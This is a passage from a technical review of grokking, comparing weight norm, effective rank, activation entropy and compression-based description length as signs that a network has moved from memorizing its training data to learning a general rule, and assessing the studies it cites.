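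The apparent result of such runs depends on how long training lasts. At ρ = 1.30, no seed grokked before step 20,000, but most had grokked by step 30,000. An experimenter who stopped at step 20,000 would have concluded that a high norm prevents generalization.

The weight norm has to stay clamped during training to have much effect on the time to grok. Rescaling the weights once and then letting training continue freely kept that time within about 15% of normal, because the norm drifted back. Starting from a low norm didn't help either, for the same reason. The matched starting norms of Minegishi and colleagues are therefore limited evidence, since the starting norm soon stops mattering.

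Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that effects of this kind depend instead on the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. A larger norm makes the same update relatively smaller. They were able to trigger grokking at chosen moments by raising this rate.

In the clamp experiment, however, the effective learning rate can account for only part of the delay. The weights were 1.5 times larger at the highest norm than at the lowest, and grokking was 19 times slower. Raising the learning rate eightfold made grokking only 1.7 to 3.2 times faster, depending on the norm.

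Clamping the norm above its natural value produced states that weight decay can't produce. The speed-up from clamping it below that value was indistinguishable from the effect of stronger weight decay. The delay law also held in a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, with an exponent about twice as large. With LayerNorm, clamping any one group of weights had only a weak effect. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few bits of a longer string, clamping the norm at a high value only reproduced the effect of weaker weight decay.

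### The norm acts mainly through the logits

Enlarging all the weights also enlarges the logits, and the clamp alone can't separate their effects. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) separates them by dividing the logits by a fixed number, called a temperature, before computing the loss. The temperature isn't a weight, so it changes the size of the logits without changing the norm.

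With cross-entropy loss, holding the norm 15% above its natural value made grokking 3.4 times slower, for example 12,600 steps instead of 3,675 at modulus 59. Truong then kept the norm high and raised the temperature until the logits were back at their usual size. This removed 83% of the delay at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. The time to memorize hardly changed, so the temperature had not just made all training faster. With squared-error loss, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, the higher norm made grokking only 1.7 to 1.9 times slower, and logit size didn't explain the slowdown.

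This fits an earlier result of Kumar and colleagues, who removed the delay on MNIST and in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues by multiplying the network's outputs by a small constant, without changing the initial norm. The weight norm influences when a network groks, but under cross-entropy it does so mostly through the size of the logits.

The size of the effect also depends on the loss function. In *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, Howe (2026) clamped the weight norm of a one-layer transformer at values from 35 to 70. With ordinary training, each 10-unit increase in the norm lengthened the delay at least 31-fold. Howe then added a loss term that pulls together the network's internal representations of pairs with the same sum. With this term, the same increase lengthened the delay only 1.22-fold. Howe ran only three seeds per setting.

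In unclamped runs, a related term that pulled together only (a, b) and (b, a) made the network generalize 2.7 times sooner than in ordinary runs, even though its weight norm peaked at 103 rather than about 57. A higher norm can therefore go with faster generalization when another part of training favours the rule.

### Reading the norm of a trained network

A falling weight norm is easy to find when training includes weight decay. In Kataria's sweep, 14 of the 20 runs with recorded norms had a real gap between memorizing and generalizing, and in all 14 the norm fell across that gap, to a median of 42% of its value at memorization. But every run used weight decay, with strengths from 0.1 to 3.0, and weight decay shrinks the norm of a memorizing network too. All 14 networks went on to generalize, so the sweep doesn't show how far the norm would have fallen in networks that kept the lookup solution.

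The norm at memorization did not predict when these networks would generalize. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares their rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.06. Networks whose norm fell faster did generalize earlier. Weight decay and the learning rate largely set how fast the norm falls, so this may only reflect that stronger weight decay shortens the delay before generalization.

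The norm at which a network groks also seems to depend on its width. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) recorded the root-mean-square size of the weights at the moment of grokking. It varied by about 15% across five networks of width 512, and was about three times as large in a network of width 256.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* tests a version of the norm that counts only the part of the weights that can change without affecting the outputs on the training examples. Weight decay can shrink this part freely. Among networks trained with Adam, this norm was lower at epoch 300 in every run that later grokked than in every run without weight decay, none of which generalized. But the runs with the weakest decay grokked from a value of 31.3, and at least one configuration that only memorized had a lower value. Any cutoff high enough to include all the grokking runs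 would therefore also have included a lookup solution.

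## Effective rank of weights and embeddings

Effective rank measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over different directions, so it can differ between networks with the same norm. Doubling every entry of the matrix doubles its norm but leaves its effective rank unchanged. On modular addition, effective rank usually falls when a network learns the rule, but it often keeps falling for thousands of steps afterwards, and it also falls in some networks that never learn a rule.

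### Counting the directions a matrix uses

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. The singular value decomposition splits this operation into separate channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number σᵢ, and outputs the result along an output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the *singular values*, and the sum of their squares is the squared Frobenius norm of the matrix.

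The *exact rank* is the number of singular values above zero. It says little about a trained network, because random initialization usually leaves every channel with at least a trace of strength. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a smoother count. Divide each singular value by their sum to get shares pᵢ, then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

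If n singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is n. If one value is much larger than the rest, the effective rank is close to 1. Some researchers square the singular values before computing the shares, which gives small singular values less influence. Two related measures, the participation ratio and the stable rank, also use squares. The table gives all these measures for a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, and for a larger one with ten singular values of 1 and 103 of 0.1.

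| Measure | Formula | Values 3 and 1 | Ten of 1, 103 of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of σᵢ > 0 | 2 | 113 |
| Effective rank, direct | shares from σᵢ | 1.75 | 65 |
| Effective rank, squared | shares from σᵢ² | 1.38 | 17 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.22 | 12.2 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 11.0 |

For the small matrix, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25 in the direct form, but 0.9 and 0.1 in the squared form. The gap is much wider for the larger matrix, where the many faint channels make up half of the total in the direct form and 9% in the squared form. Two papers could report effective ranks of 65 and 17 for the same weights, so effective ranks are comparable only if they are computed with the same formula.

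The rescaling problem of ReLU networks still partly affects effective rank, because rescaling each neuron by a different factor changes the singular values unevenly. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which form a matrix of effective rank 2. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the effective rank drops to 1.01. Weight decay reduces this problem, as it does for the norm, by discouraging such lopsided weights.

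### Why a rule can need fewer directions than a table

The embedding matrix holds one vector for each input number. In the trigonometric solution with five frequencies, each coordinate of the vector for n is a weighted sum of the same five cosines and five sines, so all 113 vectors lie in a ten-dimensional space. If these ten waves are equally strong and point in perpendicular directions, the effective rank is exactly 10.

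A lookup table only needs a distinct code for each number, so the codes can be unrelated and spread over as many as 113 directions. Random codes have an effective rank somewhat below 113 because their singular values are uneven. For 113 random vectors of length 128, the squared form gives about 73.

The larger matrix in the table resembles a five-frequency embedding that still contains small traces of its initialization. Its effective rank is 17 in the squared form, fairly close to the ten directions of the rule, but 65 in the direct form, which could easily be mistaken for the rank of a lookup table.

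A general solution can also have a high rank. In the maximum-margin solutions that Morwani and colleagues derived, each of the 56 frequencies for p = 113 appears in at least one neuron. The weights for one of the two input numbers therefore span at least 56 directions and possibly 112, out of a maximum of 113. Such a network computes addition perfectly, but its rank can be almost as high as that of a table with unrelated codes.

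### Low rank without a rule

Weight decay shrinks all the singular values of a matrix by the same factor, so on its own it doesn't change the effective rank. The rank falls because the loss restores only the directions the network needs to fit its training data. Suppose a matrix has singular values 3 and 1, and the fit needs only the first. The loss keeps the first at 3 while weight decay shrinks the second. When the second reaches 0.1, the effective rank has dropped from 1.75 to 1.15.

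This selection depends on shrinkage raising the loss. If a normalization layer makes the outputs insensitive to a matrix's overall scale, weight decay can shrink the matrix without raising the loss. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) therefore proposes a penalty that acts directly on the singular values, while minimizing the loss can still regrow directions needed for the task.

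Weight decay has a stronger effect on rank when one matrix feeds directly into another. If a channel of the product has strength σ, the penalty is smallest when each matrix contributes a strength of √σ, which gives ½(σ + σ) = σ. Penalizing the squared weights of both matrices is therefore equivalent to penalizing the sum of the product's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Singular values of 3 and 1 give a penalty of 4, while a single channel with the same Frobenius norm, √10, gives a penalty of about 3.16. The penalty therefore favours products that concentrate their strength in a few channels.

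None of this requires the training labels to follow a rule. A network can separate its training examples using only a few directions and still give wrong answers on everything else. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They measured the activations in the last layer before the output layer instead of the weights. They computed the covariance of these activations over a set of training examples, then divided the entropy of its normalized eigenvalues by the maximum possible value, ln d, where d is the number of activations. The result lies between 0 and 1, and raising d to that power gives an effective number of directions. This is the squared form, because covariance eigenvalues correspond to squared singular values.

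In a plain multilayer network trained on addition modulo 41, this entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15. The network fitted its training data within 500 steps, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer trained on the same task generalized after about 1,600 steps without its entropy falling that far.

The plain two-layer networks of He and colleagues learned the trigonometric rule, so Truong and colleagues can't be right in general when they suggest that plain networks lack the attention mechanism's tendency to learn waves. Truong and colleagues' example still shows that a low rank is not enough. Their two networks differed in how closely their main activation directions matched the sine and cosine waves of the task, and the best correlation in the plain network never exceeded 0.052. An experimenter has to know what the rule looks like to run this test.

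### Rank during grokking

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, tracked the singular values of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer. They largely followed the modular addition set-up of Nanda and colleagues and compared four training conditions:

- With 30% of the pairs and a weight decay of 1.0, the network grokked, and low-rank weights appeared just as the validation loss dropped.
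- With 30% of the pairs and no weight decay, the network neither generalized nor developed low-rank weights during the run.
- With 70% of the pairs, no weight decay and different training settings, the network generalized more gradually, and its rank followed a similar trend.
- With 90% of the pairs and no weight decay, the network moved towards low-rank weights from the beginning of training and generalized.

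The network in the last condition generalized with relatively low-rank weights, as the grokked network did, but its weight norm was much higher. This is because many of its singular values stayed above 1, whereas most of those in the grokked network were close to zero.

Yunis (2026) later wrote in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that neither grokking nor low-rank weights occur without sufficient weight decay. The 90% condition shows that the claim about low rank is too strong, because more training data can partly substitute for weight decay.

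Yunis and colleagues use "effective rank" to mean the entropy itself, without the exponential, and divide it by the exact rank to compare layers. Singular values of 3 and 1, for example, give 0.28. For a perfectly even spectrum, the score is ln R / R, where R is the rank. This is 0.038 for R = 128 but 0.012 for R = 512, so a large matrix can look simpler than a small one merely because of its size. Changes over time within one matrix don't have this problem.

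Their most direct comparison of memorizing and generalizing used CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained the same plain network on true labels and on random ones, and it reached zero training error in both cases. The inner layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, so this is what the hypothesis predicts. But the two networks learned different tasks, and the experiment doesn't provide a cutoff for deciding whether a single network has memorized its data.

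Rank also fell during ordinary training of larger networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. These networks showed no sudden move from memorizing to generalizing, so falling rank is partly a general tendency of training. One theoretical reason is that when two matrices are multiplied together and share their strength equally, stronger channels grow faster under the same force. If the loss pushes a channel of strength σ upwards with force g, the channel grows at the rate 2σg.

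This calculation assumes that the singular directions of neighbouring layers line up. Yunis and colleagues found only weak alignment in the larger networks, so they think the real mechanism may differ. Stronger weight decay lowered the rank further, and very strong decay made the weights collapse. They note that lower rank can't simply mean better generalization, because nobody knows the minimum rank a given task needs.

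The answer can also depend on which matrix is measured. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on arithmetic modulo 97, with an embedding matrix E feeding directly into a first-layer matrix W. The rank of E stayed largely stable. The rank of W dropped as the network fitted the training data, levelled off, and dropped again around the time of grokking. The rank of the product EW fell under all three optimizer settings.

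The outputs depend on the embedding E and on W only through their product, and W can undo any invertible change to E. E can therefore keep many directions that don't affect the product, so the product is a better guide to what the network computes. But AlquBoj and colleagues conclude that rank alone doesn't capture the onset of grokking. The rank kept changing after generalization only when the embedding had a higher learning rate than the other weights.

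### Measuring activations instead of weights

Activations reflect both the weights and the inputs, so they can show which directions the network uses on actual examples. In their main experiment, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. Over ten runs, the activation entropy fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at grokking. With 128 activations, this is a drop from about 44 effective directions to 19. The first sharp drop in entropy (more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps) came before grokking in every run, by an average of 1,020 steps.

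The average entropy at grokking was 0.609, and single runs grokked at values from 0.584 to 0.654. The paper describes 0.609 as a threshold that every run crosses before it generalizes, but a run that groks at 0.654 has not yet fallen to 0.609. The evidence that entropy falls first comes instead from the sharp-drop criterion. The typical value also depends on the task. For composing permutations of five objects, it was 0.655, and the sharp drop came before grokking in only five of ten runs, which the paper attributes to the short training time in the other five.

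To test whether the falling entropy matters, they blended 10% of another example's representation into each example during training. This kept the entropy up and delayed grokking from 14,360 to 19,420 steps on average. When they also rescaled the weights to match the norm of ordinary runs, 28 of 30 runs grokked, after 22,664 steps on average, so the norm can't explain the delay. But blending also adds some wrong information to every example and changes the gradients, which could slow learning regardless of entropy. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

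*Less is More* (2025) uses a different notion of dimension, called *intrinsic dimension*. A circle spans two directions in space, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a point can move along it in only one way. The estimator compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first with probability x⁻ᵈ. For example, if the second neighbour is more than twice as far away for a quarter of the points, the estimated dimension is 2.

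The experiment applied this estimate to small neighbourhoods of activations in a two-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 197. The average dimension rose in the first few thousand steps. In the runs that grokked, it then fell significantly, starting around when validation accuracy began to rise. In the runs trained on only 10% or 15% of the pairs, which didn't generalize, it stayed mostly flat after the initial rise. All the activations came from training examples, so the measure doesn't require a test set.

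These runs also differed in the amount of training data, which could affect the dimension on its own. The estimator assumes that points are spread evenly within each neighbourhood, and the absolute size of its estimate depends on how many points the experimenter samples. A single estimate from a finished network would therefore be hard to interpret, so *Less is More* relies on changes in dimension during training.

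Rank can rise or fall as a network generalizes. When test accuracy rose in two stages in Fan and colleagues' 12-layer networks, the rank of the activations increased during the first stage and decreased during the second. A monitor that used only falling rank to detect generalization would have missed the first stage.

### Rank at grokking overstates the final rank

A network's rank at the moment of grokking may differ greatly from its rank after further training. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tested this with a two-layer network on addition and multiplication modulo 59, running six seeds per setting for 200,000 steps. Truong clamped the total weight norm at different multiples ρ of its natural value at grokking and measured the embedding's effective rank in its squared form.

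In the settings that grokked fastest on addition, the rank was about 50 at grokking and about 7 after long training. In the slowest setting, it fell from about 10 to 4. Truong estimates that the rank measured at grokking was typically three to five times too high, with a median of 3.3. The rounded figures above imply a wider range, from about 2.5 times in the slowest setting to about 7 times in the fastest settings.

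A random embedding of 59 vectors of length 128 has a squared effective rank of about 47. The fast networks' embeddings had about the same effective rank, even though the networks had reached at least 90% test accuracy, the criterion for grokking here. Anyone judging by rank alone would have mistaken these networks for lookup tables.

In one setting, with the norm clamped at ρ = 1.00, the embedding's effective rank barely fell after grokking, from about 46 to 42. At ρ = 1.05, it fell from about 48 to 12. The network at ρ = 1.00 still answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly, with test accuracy levelling off near 0.99, so a high-rank embedding doesn't prove that a network uses a lookup solution.

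Truong timed the compression by measuring how many steps after grokking the network took to complete 90% of its remaining drop in rank. The median lag was 18,000 steps on addition and 17,000 on multiplication, about as long as grokking itself had taken. The lag ranged from roughly 11,000 steps with an 80% threshold to 25,000 with a 95% threshold, so it is safest to say only that it was at least 10,000 steps. Because the measure starts at grokking and counts only the remaining drop, it can't be negative, and it can show a long lag even for a network that has already done most of its compressing.

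The overstatement also occurred without the clamp. With ordinary weight decay, the median rank fell from 37 at grokking to 18 on addition, and from 23 to 3 on parity (deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones). All three rank formulas gave values that were too high at grokking on addition. Effective rank was 2.5 to 2.6 times too high, participation ratio 2.2 times, and stable rank 1.4 to 1.7 times.

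A one-layer transformer without normalization showed a smaller effect. Training it to convergence revealed that its embedding rank at grokking was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. The median lag was about 27,000 steps. These results are less certain because only 16 of the 21 clamped runs reached 90% test accuracy.

### The effect of LayerNorm

Truong then compared three networks under ordinary weight decay to see how much of the total compression each had completed by the time it grokked. Two of the networks were transformers that differed only in whether they had LayerNorm.

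| Network | Share of compression finished at grokking | Rank at grokking ÷ final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.66 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer without LayerNorm | 0.87 | about 1.5 |
| Transformer with LayerNorm | 0.25 | about 3.2 |

Adding LayerNorm thus moved most of the compression from before grokking to after it. The exact figures are uncertain because this comparison used few seeds and at most 60,000 steps. Truong tested a version of one natural explanation, that LayerNorm lets the network answer correctly regardless of the embedding's scale and so weakens the pressure to compress. The test normalized only the size of each embedding vector, with success criteria fixed in advance. The explanation failed because that network had finished 90% of its compression by the time it grokked, much like the transformer without LayerNorm.

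The final rank can mislead too. With a weight decay of 0.5, some two-layer networks grokked at a rank of about 22 and plateaued there, but much later their rank collapsed to about 4 while their weight norm roughly doubled. Stopping training on the plateau would have given the wrong final rank. On modular arithmetic with ordinary weight decay, the final rank of the two-layer networks rose with the strength of the decay, the opposite of what Yunis and colleagues saw in larger networks.

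Truong doesn't identify any published study that reached a wrong conclusion by measuring rank at grokking, but there is independent evidence that measuring then could mislead. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022), whom Truong cites, saw the intrinsic dimension of activations rise briefly as networks began to generalize on modular division, then fall below its earlier level.

### Whether compression comes before or after generalization

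Yunis and colleagues found that low rank appears together with generalization, the entropy study found that compression comes before generalization, and the audit found that it comes after. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the entropy study measured when the first sharp drop occurs, while the audit measured when the drop remaining after grokking is nearly complete. A single curve can begin to fall sharply 1,000 steps before grokking and level off 18,000 steps after it. Entropy kept falling after grokking in all ten of Truong and colleagues' main runs, by 0.039 on average.

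The two studies also measured different things. One used activations in a transformer trained for up to 50,000 steps, and the other mainly used the embedding weights of a two-layer network trained for 200,000. The entropy study defined grokking as reaching 99% test accuracy, and the audit used 90%, which makes compression look earlier relative to grokking in the entropy study and later in the audit. The difference in thresholds is too small to explain the gap between the results, since compression in the audit still lagged grokking on addition by 20,000 steps with a 99% threshold.

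The studies aren't independent, because Truong Xuan Khanh is the first author of the entropy study, from April 2026, and the sole author of the audit, from July. The audit lists the entropy study in its references but doesn't compare the two results. Measuring both quantities in the same runs would show how they are related, and Truong proposes this kind of experiment as future work.

The disagreement with Yunis and colleagues may be even smaller. They wrote that the onset of low-rank behaviour coincides with the drop in validation loss, which is compatible with further compression later. They also largely followed the set-up of Nanda and colleagues, whose transformer has no LayerNorm. Truong found that 87% of the compression in that kind of network was finished by the time of grokking.

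### Small singular values can be essential

We
 directions can matter even when the effective rank is low. Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 0.1, so its effective rank is only 1.06. If the strong direction adds the same amount to the scores of the right answer and its closest rival, only the weak direction separates them. Removing the weak direction changes the squared norm of the matrix by 0.01%, but the network can no longer choose the right answer. Small differences also decide the answer in the trigonometric rule with a single frequency, where the closest wrong answers score almost as high as the right one.

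Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, found a similar contrast in trained transformers. Two-layer networks with about 300,000 parameters learned addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, and some also learned x² + y². During grokking, a single channel came to dominate the attention matrices that decide which inputs the network compares. The weights still kept their full exact rank, and removing the smaller singular values in each layer destroyed performance. Methods that compress networks by such truncation could therefore do the same.

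Xu also reports that multiplying all the weights by 0.95 or 1.05 destroyed performance, even though this leaves the relative sizes of the singular values, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged. These networks were fragile in general, so their failure after truncation doesn't prove that the directions with small singular values held a specific part of the rule. In the larger networks of Yunis and colleagues, by contrast, keeping only the top half of the singular values in every matrix outside the final layer preserved nearly all of the performance.

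Xu treated all the weights at each checkpoint as one long vector and found that four to eight directions captured the path of training. Xu calls the solutions low-dimensional in this sense, which is unrelated to the rank of the weights. For example, a matrix that grows steadily from zero to the identity matrix moves along a single straight line but ends with the highest possible rank.

By this measure, lookup solutions looked simpler than general ones. In the networks trained on three tasks, the main direction accounted for about 70–80% of the movement when they trained without weight decay and only memorized, and about 50–55% when they grokked.

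## Description length measured by compressing the weights

A low effective rank makes a matrix shorter to write down, but so do repeated values, zeros and coarse rounding. Description length measures all these savings together, in bits. Networks usually become more compressible when they grok modular arithmetic. The compression method affects how clearly this shows, and weights can also become more compressible without the network learning a rule.

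### Bits for the model plus bits for the answers

The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. As Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put it, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Rissanen's original version uses a *two-part code*. Imagine a sender who knows the answers to all the training questions and a receiver who knows only the questions. The sender first transmits a model, then the extra information the receiver needs to recover the answers from the model's predictions. If the model gives the correct answer a probability q, an efficient code spends −log₂ q bits on it. This is 0 bits if the model is certain, 1 bit if q is one half, and 6.8 bits if the model guesses at random among 113 answers. The total is

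description length = bits for the model + Σ −log₂ q(correct answer)

For addition modulo 113 with 20% of the pairs in training, there are about 2,550 answers to send. The table compares four ways of sending them, assuming a short program for the trigonometric rule takes 1,000 bits.

| What the sender transmits | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 17,400 | 17,400 |
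| Lookup table for half the pairs | 8,700 | 8,700 | 17,400 |
| Lookup table for all the pairs | 17,400 | 0 | 17,400 |
| The rule | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A table only moves bits from the second part to the first, while the rule becomes the shorter description after about 150 pairs.

Real networks take far more bits to describe than either. A one-layer transformer of the usual size for this task has roughly 225,000 weights, which take 7.2 million bits at 32 bits each. That is more than 400 times the length of the plain list of answers, whether or not the network has learned the rule. The sender can save bits by rounding the weights, but coarser rounding makes the predictions worse and lengthens the second part. The result therefore depends on the chosen precision. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the difficulties of using two-part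 codes for neural networks.

### Kolmogorov complexity and compressed files

The ideal measure of a model's length is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while a string of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the string itself.

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction.

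A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original, so their combined length is still an upper bound on K. A small compressed file therefore proves that the original is simple, but a large one may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern. The compression program bzip2, for example, exploits repeated sequences and uneven symbol frequencies. It can't recognize that 113 rounded numbers lie on a cosine wave, although a one-line program could generate them.

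### Removing detail that the network doesn't need

The random detail in trained weights hardly compresses at all, so DeMoss and colleagues compress a simplified copy of the network. They adapted the idea from Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), who simulated two mixing liquids and smoothed the picture before compressing it. DeMoss and colleagues use the training loss to decide which details they can discard. Their algorithm works as follows:

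1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a bin width Δ, which apply to the whole network.
2. Split each weight matrix into its singular-value channels and keep the strongest until their shares add up to at least τ. Storing k channels of an m × n matrix takes k(m + n) numbers instead of mn, so leave the matrix as it is if this saves nothing. For a 128 × 512 matrix, truncation saves space with up to 102 channels.
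3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Run the simplified network on the training data, and reject it if its loss differs from the original loss by ε or more.
5. Compress an accepted network with bzip2 and record the file size.
6. Repeat with new values of τ and Δ, which an optimizer chooses in light of the earlier results, and keep the smallest file.

The algorithm needs no test set. DeMoss and colleagues report that it compresses networks 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches.

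Loss is measured in nats, so random guessing among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7. The main results use ε = 1, which allows a network with almost no loss to worsen until it typically gives the correct answer a probability of about 37%. This can add as much as 1.44 bits per answer to the second part of the code, or about 3,700 bits for 2,550 pairs. A larger ε allows smaller files, but complexity rose and fell during training at every tolerance tested.

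### Complexity during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six seeds per setting. The networks for addition and multiplication had one layer and trained on 20% of the pairs, while those for subtraction and division had two layers and trained on 30%. The researchers trained some networks without regularization, some with weight decay, and some with a regularizer they designed, which combines weight decay, random noise added to the weights at every step, and a penalty on *spectral entropy*, the logarithm of the effective rank.

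On all four operations, the complexity of networks trained with the full regularizer rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. The unregularized networks never generalized, and their complexity tended to stay high.

The regularizer's entropy penalty lowers the rank that step 2 exploits, and its noise prevents the network from using the fine detail that step 3 removes, so it is unsurprising that these networks were the most compressible at the end of training. The timing of the changes in complexity is more informative, because complexity rose during memorization even though the regularizer was active.

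The networks in this comparison that kept the lookup solution were also the ones trained without regularization, which could partly explain their high complexity. A better control is a regularized network that memorizes without ever generalizing.

### How much depends on the compressor

When DeMoss and colleagues ran bzip2 on the raw weights, the file size stayed almost constant throughout training, with only small dips around step 1,000, when the regularized networks generalized. Rounding the weights without truncating the singular values gave files about twice as large as the full method did. With rounding alone, the rise and fall still appeared in networks trained with the full regularizer, but not for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the compression method is too weak.

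In *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis*, Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result with gzip, another standard compressor. They trained networks of 0.6 to 13.7 million parameters on growing numbers of clothing images. Test accuracy improved with more data, but the gzip size of the weights showed no meaningful relation to accuracy.

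They had more success with a measure based on the *block decomposition method*. This method cuts a grid of zeros and ones into small blocks, usually 4 × 4, and looks up the complexity of each distinct block in a precomputed table. Researchers built the table by simulating a huge number of very small programs. The more of these programs print a pattern, the simpler it counts as being. Each distinct block adds to the total its complexity plus log₂ of the number of times it occurs.

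Applying this method to real weights usually means reducing each to one bit, which discards most of the information. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues instead round each weight to 8 bits and analyse the first bits of all the weights as one grid, the second bits as another, and so on. In a grokking run on arithmetic modulo 97, their measure stayed high while validation loss was high, fell when that loss reached zero after about 1,000 epochs, and then kept falling. They warn that the total may be too high because adding up the grids' complexities ignores patterns shared between grids.

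*Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also applies block decomposition to the weights. It sorts the weights in each layer into four equal groups by size, so shrinking every weight in a layer by the same factor doesn't change the result. In a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97, complexity stayed high during memorization, dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000. It stayed high in networks trained on random labels, which supports the link between lower complexity and generalization.

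In another control, shuffling the weights of a network that had generalized returned its complexity almost to the initial level. The measure therefore depends on how the weights are arranged, but shuffling would also destroy the regular bands of a low-rank matrix in a network that had learned no rule. Effective rank, stable rank and the nuclear norm fell at the same time as the block measure, so all of them may reflect the same loss of rank. The paper also gives the network's size as more than 1.5 billion parameters, but the stated depth and width imply about 150 million.

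Zhang, Shen and colleagues also built a simplified learner whose complexity they can calculate. It has one weight for every pair of frequencies, or 9,409 weights for p = 97. Memorizing uses nearly all of them, while the rule for addition needs only the 97 that pair a frequency with itself. Each weight takes 13.2 bits to locate and 32 bits for its value, so memorizing takes about 425,000 bits and the addition rule about 4,400. But the learner includes a step that deletes small weights, so its simplification is partly built in. The researchers present it as a source of hypotheses and do not claim that transformers work the same way.

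### Bounds on test error

A short description can, in principle, guarantee good performance on unseen data. DeMoss and colleagues use a bound from Lotfi and colleagues (2024), which holds with probability 1 − δ for n randomly chosen training examples:

test error ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

There are few short models, so one that fits the examples is unlikely to do so by luck and has probably found a real pattern. Test error can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if its right-hand side is below 1. With 2,550 examples, K must be below about 5,100 bits, or 0.02 bits per weight for a typical one-layer transformer, and the 17,400-bit lookup table exceeds this limit. Even for a 1,000-bit program that implements the rule, the bound guarantees only that the test error is below about 45%, at 95% confidence.

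None of the networks that DeMoss and colleagues trained came under the limit, so all their bounds were *vacuous*, meaning they ruled nothing out. The researchers attribute this to large networks and small datasets. Their regularizer gave the lowest bounds, but the evidence that compression is associated with generalization in these networks is still empirical.

Yang and colleagues avoid compressing the weights by using a *prequential code*. The sender and receiver start with identical networks, train them on each block of answers once it has been sent, and use the networks' predictions to encode the next block. The *regret* is the total length of this code minus the bits needed to encode the same answers with the final network. On modular addition, the code would keep needing at least 6.8 bits for each unrelated new pair if the network only stored answers, but would soon need almost none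 if the network learned the rule.

Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between test and training error. This is partly expected, because the code uses each block as a test set before the network trains on it.

The expected regret is provably at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights, unless the weights come close to revealing the exact training labels. They do under strong memorization, so the bound may not apply to lookup solutions.

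Their bound on test error is also vacuous for any network with no training errors. If such a network gets every test example wrong, the chance that a random split would put exactly those examples in the test set is one divided by the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes with a probability below a certain threshold, and that threshold is smaller than this chance, so the bound can't exclude a test error of 100%.

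### Shorter weights without a new algorithm

The rescaling problem of ReLU networks also affects compressed size, because DeMoss and colleagues use one bin width for the whole network. Suppose the incoming and outgoing weights of a ReLU layer are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and need a precision of 0.01. Each weight then takes about 7.6 bits. If we multiply the incoming weights by 1,000 and divide the outgoing ones by 1,000, the outgoing weights need a precision of 0.00001. At that bin width, each incoming weight takes 27.6 bits.

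Weight decay can also make a network more compressible before it learns the rule. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97. Weight decay shrank the initial random weights to 2% of their size by step 4,000. Over the same period, the effective rank of one weight matrix fell to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked.

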